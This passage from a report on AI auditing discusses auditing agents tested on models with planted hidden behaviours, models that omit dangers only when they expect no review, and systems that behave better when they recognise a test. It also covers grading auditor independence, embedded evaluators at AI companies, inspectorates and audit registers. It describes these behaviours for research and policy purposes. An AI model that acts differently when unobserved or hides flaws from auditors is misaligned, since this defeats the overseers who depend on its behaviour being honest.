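| All models, ordinary conversation only | 35.5% | 77% |
| All models, best tool | 58.0% | 84% |
| Easiest group of models, average of all tools | 51.3% | 82% |
| Hardest group of models, average of all tools | 22.2% | 74% |

The best tool used a second AI model to write many different opening passages for the audited model to continue. It helped mostly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents. No tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about 2 percentage points on the hardest group, the models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession.

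More access did not always help. Tools that read or altered the models' internal values did worse overall than the best text-only tools. One of them, meant to make a model more honest, lowered the success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 percent because it often produced false confessions, which the agent then followed. In the detection rate formula, v × q × r, a tool that raises v, the share of faults that leave a visible trace, can lower q, the share of those faults that the auditor finds.

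An average also doesn't show which flaws an auditor is good at finding. Using ordinary conversation alone, the agent recognised the models that withhold information to protect animals in 60 of 64 runs, but it recognised those that defer to users' mistakes in only 17. When it could also read summaries of earlier automated tests, it recognised the first group in 37 runs and the second in 41. A regulator that tested auditors only on the first flaw would choose conversation alone, which is the worse method for finding the second.

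Having ten guesses and knowing that there was something to find raised the agent's detection rates, but a stronger agent or a human expert might do better. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge on their own.

#### Clean systems in the test

All 56 AuditBench models have a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model. A proficiency test needs both clean models and models with planted behaviours. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built five pairs of models that show why. Only one model in each pair misbehaves, for instance by leaving obvious dangers out of its advice, and it does so only when its instructions suggest that nobody will review its answers.

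The researchers tried ten known techniques for making models reveal hidden behaviour and collected 100 answers from each model for each technique. The flawed and clean models showed the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates. Without the clean models for comparison, an auditor could have counted the flawed models' bad answers as successes.

Kane and colleagues' own method separated the pairs. They trained both models in each pair on examples of the bad behaviour, but let only a small share of the adjustable parameters change, typically 3 to 10 percent. The model that already had the behaviour learned it faster. The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour, but does have to guess which behaviour to look for and needs permission to train the model. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

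They also show that testers have to check that training has produced the intended flaw in each model. They screened models from the AuditBench collection for how clearly each showed its behaviour, and kept seven. If training did not produce the flaw, an auditor who does not report it has made no mistake.

#### From planted flaws to real violations

The detection rate for planted flaws could be used to correct a published pass rate, but only if the flaws are about as hard to find as real violations. In the example of 200 hiring tools, the auditors caught a third of the real violators. If they had caught half of the planted flaws because those were easier to find, the correction would put the share of violators at 18 percent instead of 27. Random re-audits avoid this problem because they look for violations that actually occur, so the two methods are best used together.

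To test whether audits detect legal non-compliance, testers have to plant breaches of the law. They could train a CV-sorting tool to reject applicants who took parental leave, or remove a serious hazard from a risk plan. Tests for auditors who work from documents could start with the fictional files in AIReg-Bench, which Marino and colleagues built to test whether language models can assess compliance with the AI Act. Human auditors could take the same test, but its organisers would have to drop the files on which the legal experts disagreed.

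The test also has to stay secret. Anyone can download the AuditBench models, so other researchers can repeat the experiment, but auditors can also practise on them. A regulator would need to keep commissioning new flawed systems and, ideally, include them in an auditor's ordinary work without identifying them. An auditor who knows which client is fake will take more care with it, much as some AI systems behave better when they recognise a test.

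### Reporting grades instead of a pass

A single word such as "conforms" does not separate what the auditor concluded from how thoroughly the auditor looked. Some AI evaluators already report the two separately. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's report on automated research, for example, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion if it had had only the company's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

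The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues would grade audits by the strength of the conclusions they can support. Higher levels require more access and extend the audit from one system to the company's systems, procedures and risks as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Each report would state the audit's scope, conclusions and reasoning in a standard format.

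The levels would stop readers from treating a pass on a shallow audit as equal to a pass on a deep one. Suppose nine of ten companies pass at level 1 and three of six pass at level 2. The combined pass rate is 75 percent, and it would rise if companies switched to the easier level 1 audit. Publishing the two rates separately would expose the switch. But nobody has measured how many more faults a level 2 audit finds, so readers couldn't infer a detection rate from the level.

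A grade can also describe the audited system. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose a "maturity matrix" that rates a system against good practice at every stage, from the decision to build it to monitoring it in use. They tried it on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. The trial found specific problems in both systems. It did not test whether higher-rated systems do less harm, which they leave to longer studies.

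#### Grading the auditor's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, which is for audits of AI agents, grades an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales.

| Scale | Question | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Who controls the auditor? | The company reviews itself | Someone other than the company appoints and pays the auditor, with enforceable access |
| Substrate | Do the auditor's AI tools share components with the audited system? | They run on the same model | A human, or a tool that doesn't rely on machine learning, repeats the important checks |
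| Evidence | Who could have falsified the records? | The audited agent itself | Not even the company running the agent could have done so unnoticed |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor whom a regulator appoints and pays would still get only a 1 if the evidence consisted of ordinary logs under the company's control. The rule is strict because a forged log can mislead even the most independent auditor. METR and Redwood's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in would score badly on the second scale wherever it relied only on AI agents, because those agents ran on a model that had taken part in the attack.

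Authentic records can still be incomplete, so the protocol also checks what each record covers and omits. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a provider that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and found that 298 pages had changed. The new version was the same length as the old one on 294 of those pages, so a check that recorded only length would have missed nearly every change, however secure its records were.

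If someone has measured the auditor's performance, the report should also state a *detection floor* (roughly the share of faults the audit can reliably find) and a *false-flag rate* (how often it reports a fault that isn't there). With these two numbers and an estimate of the share of systems that comply, a reader could calculate how likely a passing system is to comply.

The protocol's best-known number comes from a model, not from real audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would reveal 5.9 percent of the faults it could in principle detect. They assume that 90 percent of the misses by an AI auditor from the same model family share a cause with those of the audited agent, and that the internal team reports 60 percent of what it finds. Those two assumptions alone give nearly the same result, since 60 percent of the remaining 10 percent is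 6 percent. The calculation shows how quickly weaknesses multiply, but a different assumption about shared errors would give a very different figure. Ghanem and Al-Bander also acknowledge that a company could earn a high grade with an audit that checks the wrong things.

### Assessors inside AI companies

Since the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators, called *embedded assessors*, work in their offices to find faults that outside tests miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators who test only the final version of a model could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, also points out that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its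 monitoring covers every use of a model.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR has "employee-like access" and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding equity in the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

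OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Each agreement covers a different subject. For example, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, while Goodfire will mainly advise the company's own researchers. Transluce described its terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo did so in statements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

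| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Not fixed in the announcement | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions; statements by staff need its confirmation or independent proof | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on models used only inside the company |

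The agreements contain some useful protections. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something its staff said. Transluce takes no payment, will publish which access requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR likewise had the right to disclose redactions in its November assessment of Anthropic's research.

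Transluce's report can't cover OpenAI's internal-only models, even though finding risks before a model is released is one of the main reasons for embedding assessors. If Transluce found ten serious faults and four were in those models, the public would learn of at most six. The board's committee would learn of all ten, so the arrangement could improve OpenAI's decisions even if it doesn't give outsiders an accurate picture.

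Critics say OpenAI has not kept the promise of "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

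The cost may be high. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the company and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, and that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. An assessor that has built a large business on one partnership may find it hard to publish something that would end that partnership. Assessors who spend a long time in the same office could also become more lenient, as factory auditors seemed to after repeat visits.

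Embedded assessors can raise the detection rate, but their findings can't yet be combined into a pass rate because they examine different questions at different companies, under different terms. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers make specific safety claims for assessors to verify or refute. Apollo will assess four such claims at OpenAI, including that training did not encourage models to undermine human control and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. If several companies made the same claims in the same words, readers could compare the results. But a company that wrote its own claims could choose ones that are easy to confirm.

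### A body that inspects the auditors

Re-audits and planted-flaw tests need an organiser that neither the auditors nor their clients control. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw bad auditors' accreditation. They also want rules that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before anyone moves between an AI company and an audit firm.

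An inspector, unlike a client, can compare auditors by re-auditing a random sample of the systems each one passed. Suppose firm A passes 95 percent of the systems it audits and firm B passes 80 percent. Firm A may have better clients or lower standards. If the inspector re-audits 50 random passes from each firm and finds that 15 of firm A's and 3 of firm B's were wrong, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it suggests that firm A's higher pass rate reflects lower standards.

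An inspector's standards can drift, which is why outsiders can't fully explain the 2025 fall in the PCAOB's deficiency rate. An AI inspectorate could reduce this problem by having inspectors re-grade some old audit files every year. The names and dates would need to be disguised so that inspectors couldn't tell which files were old. If they found fewer deficiencies in those files than their predecessors had, the standard would have slipped.

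Inspecting auditors is expensive, and it takes experts away from auditing when AI experts are already scarce. The PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of US public companies, spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A new inspectorate for AI could start by checking a small random sample of audits and planting flaws in systems submitted for audit, since both test the auditors' work directly. It could review the auditors' internal procedures later.

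### A public register of audits

None of this helps if unfavourable audits are left out of the pass rate. A public register would record every audit when the maker hires the auditor, and later record how it ended. It would also show whether the maker had sought an audit of the system before, from which auditor, and what it had changed since. The following figures are for 100 systems in an invented register.

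| How the audit ended | Systems |
|---|---|
| Passed at the first attempt | 70 |
| Passed later, after repairs | 8 |
| Passed later, with no change to the system | 4 |
| Failed | 6 |
| Withdrawn before a result | 9 |
| Still under way | 3 |

Of the 88 systems with a result, 82 (93 percent) passed. If withdrawn systems are included, the pass rate is 85 percent, and 72 percent passed at the first attempt. A reader with the register could calculate all three rates and would know to look more closely at the four systems that passed later without any change.

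Medicine offers some evidence that registration matters. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large trials of heart treatments funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had begun to register their trials and main outcomes in advance, two of 25 did. Other changes in how researchers run trials may have contributed, but the drop is consistent with researchers having earlier been able to pick which outcome to emphasise.

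A register costs little compared with re-audits, since auditors already know when they start and finish. The most likely way around it is for a maker to pay for an informal "readiness review", repair or hide any problems it finds, and register only the audit it expects to pass. The rules would have to define when an audit begins, perhaps with the first paid examination of the system. Publishing withdrawals might also discourage companies from volunteering for audits, so a voluntary scheme could publish only totals and show the individual entries to regulators.

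The register would list only systems that someone has begun to audit, so the regulator also needs a list of the systems that require an audit. New York City still lacks such a list for hiring tools.

### What a published pass rate should state

For the 200 hiring tools, "90 percent passed" could become "180 of 200 passed, but a re-audit of 45 random passes found nine violators, so an estimated 19 to 39 percent of the tools break the law". A full statement would give:

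- what counts as one result (a system, an audit or a single legal duty), the period covered, and how many systems had to have an audit
- how many audits began, and how many ended in a pass, a failure, a withdrawal or no conclusion, with repeat attempts shown separately
- which legal requirements the audit criteria cover and which they leave out
- which versions the auditors examined, on what kind of cases, and when each result expires
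- what the auditors could see and test, which requests the companies refused, and whether redactions affected the conclusions
- who chose and paid the auditors, and whether their AI tools run on the same models as the audited systems
- how many passes someone re-audited, how they were chosen, how many proved wrong, and the margin of error
- how many planted flaws the auditors found, of what kind, and how often they failed a clean system
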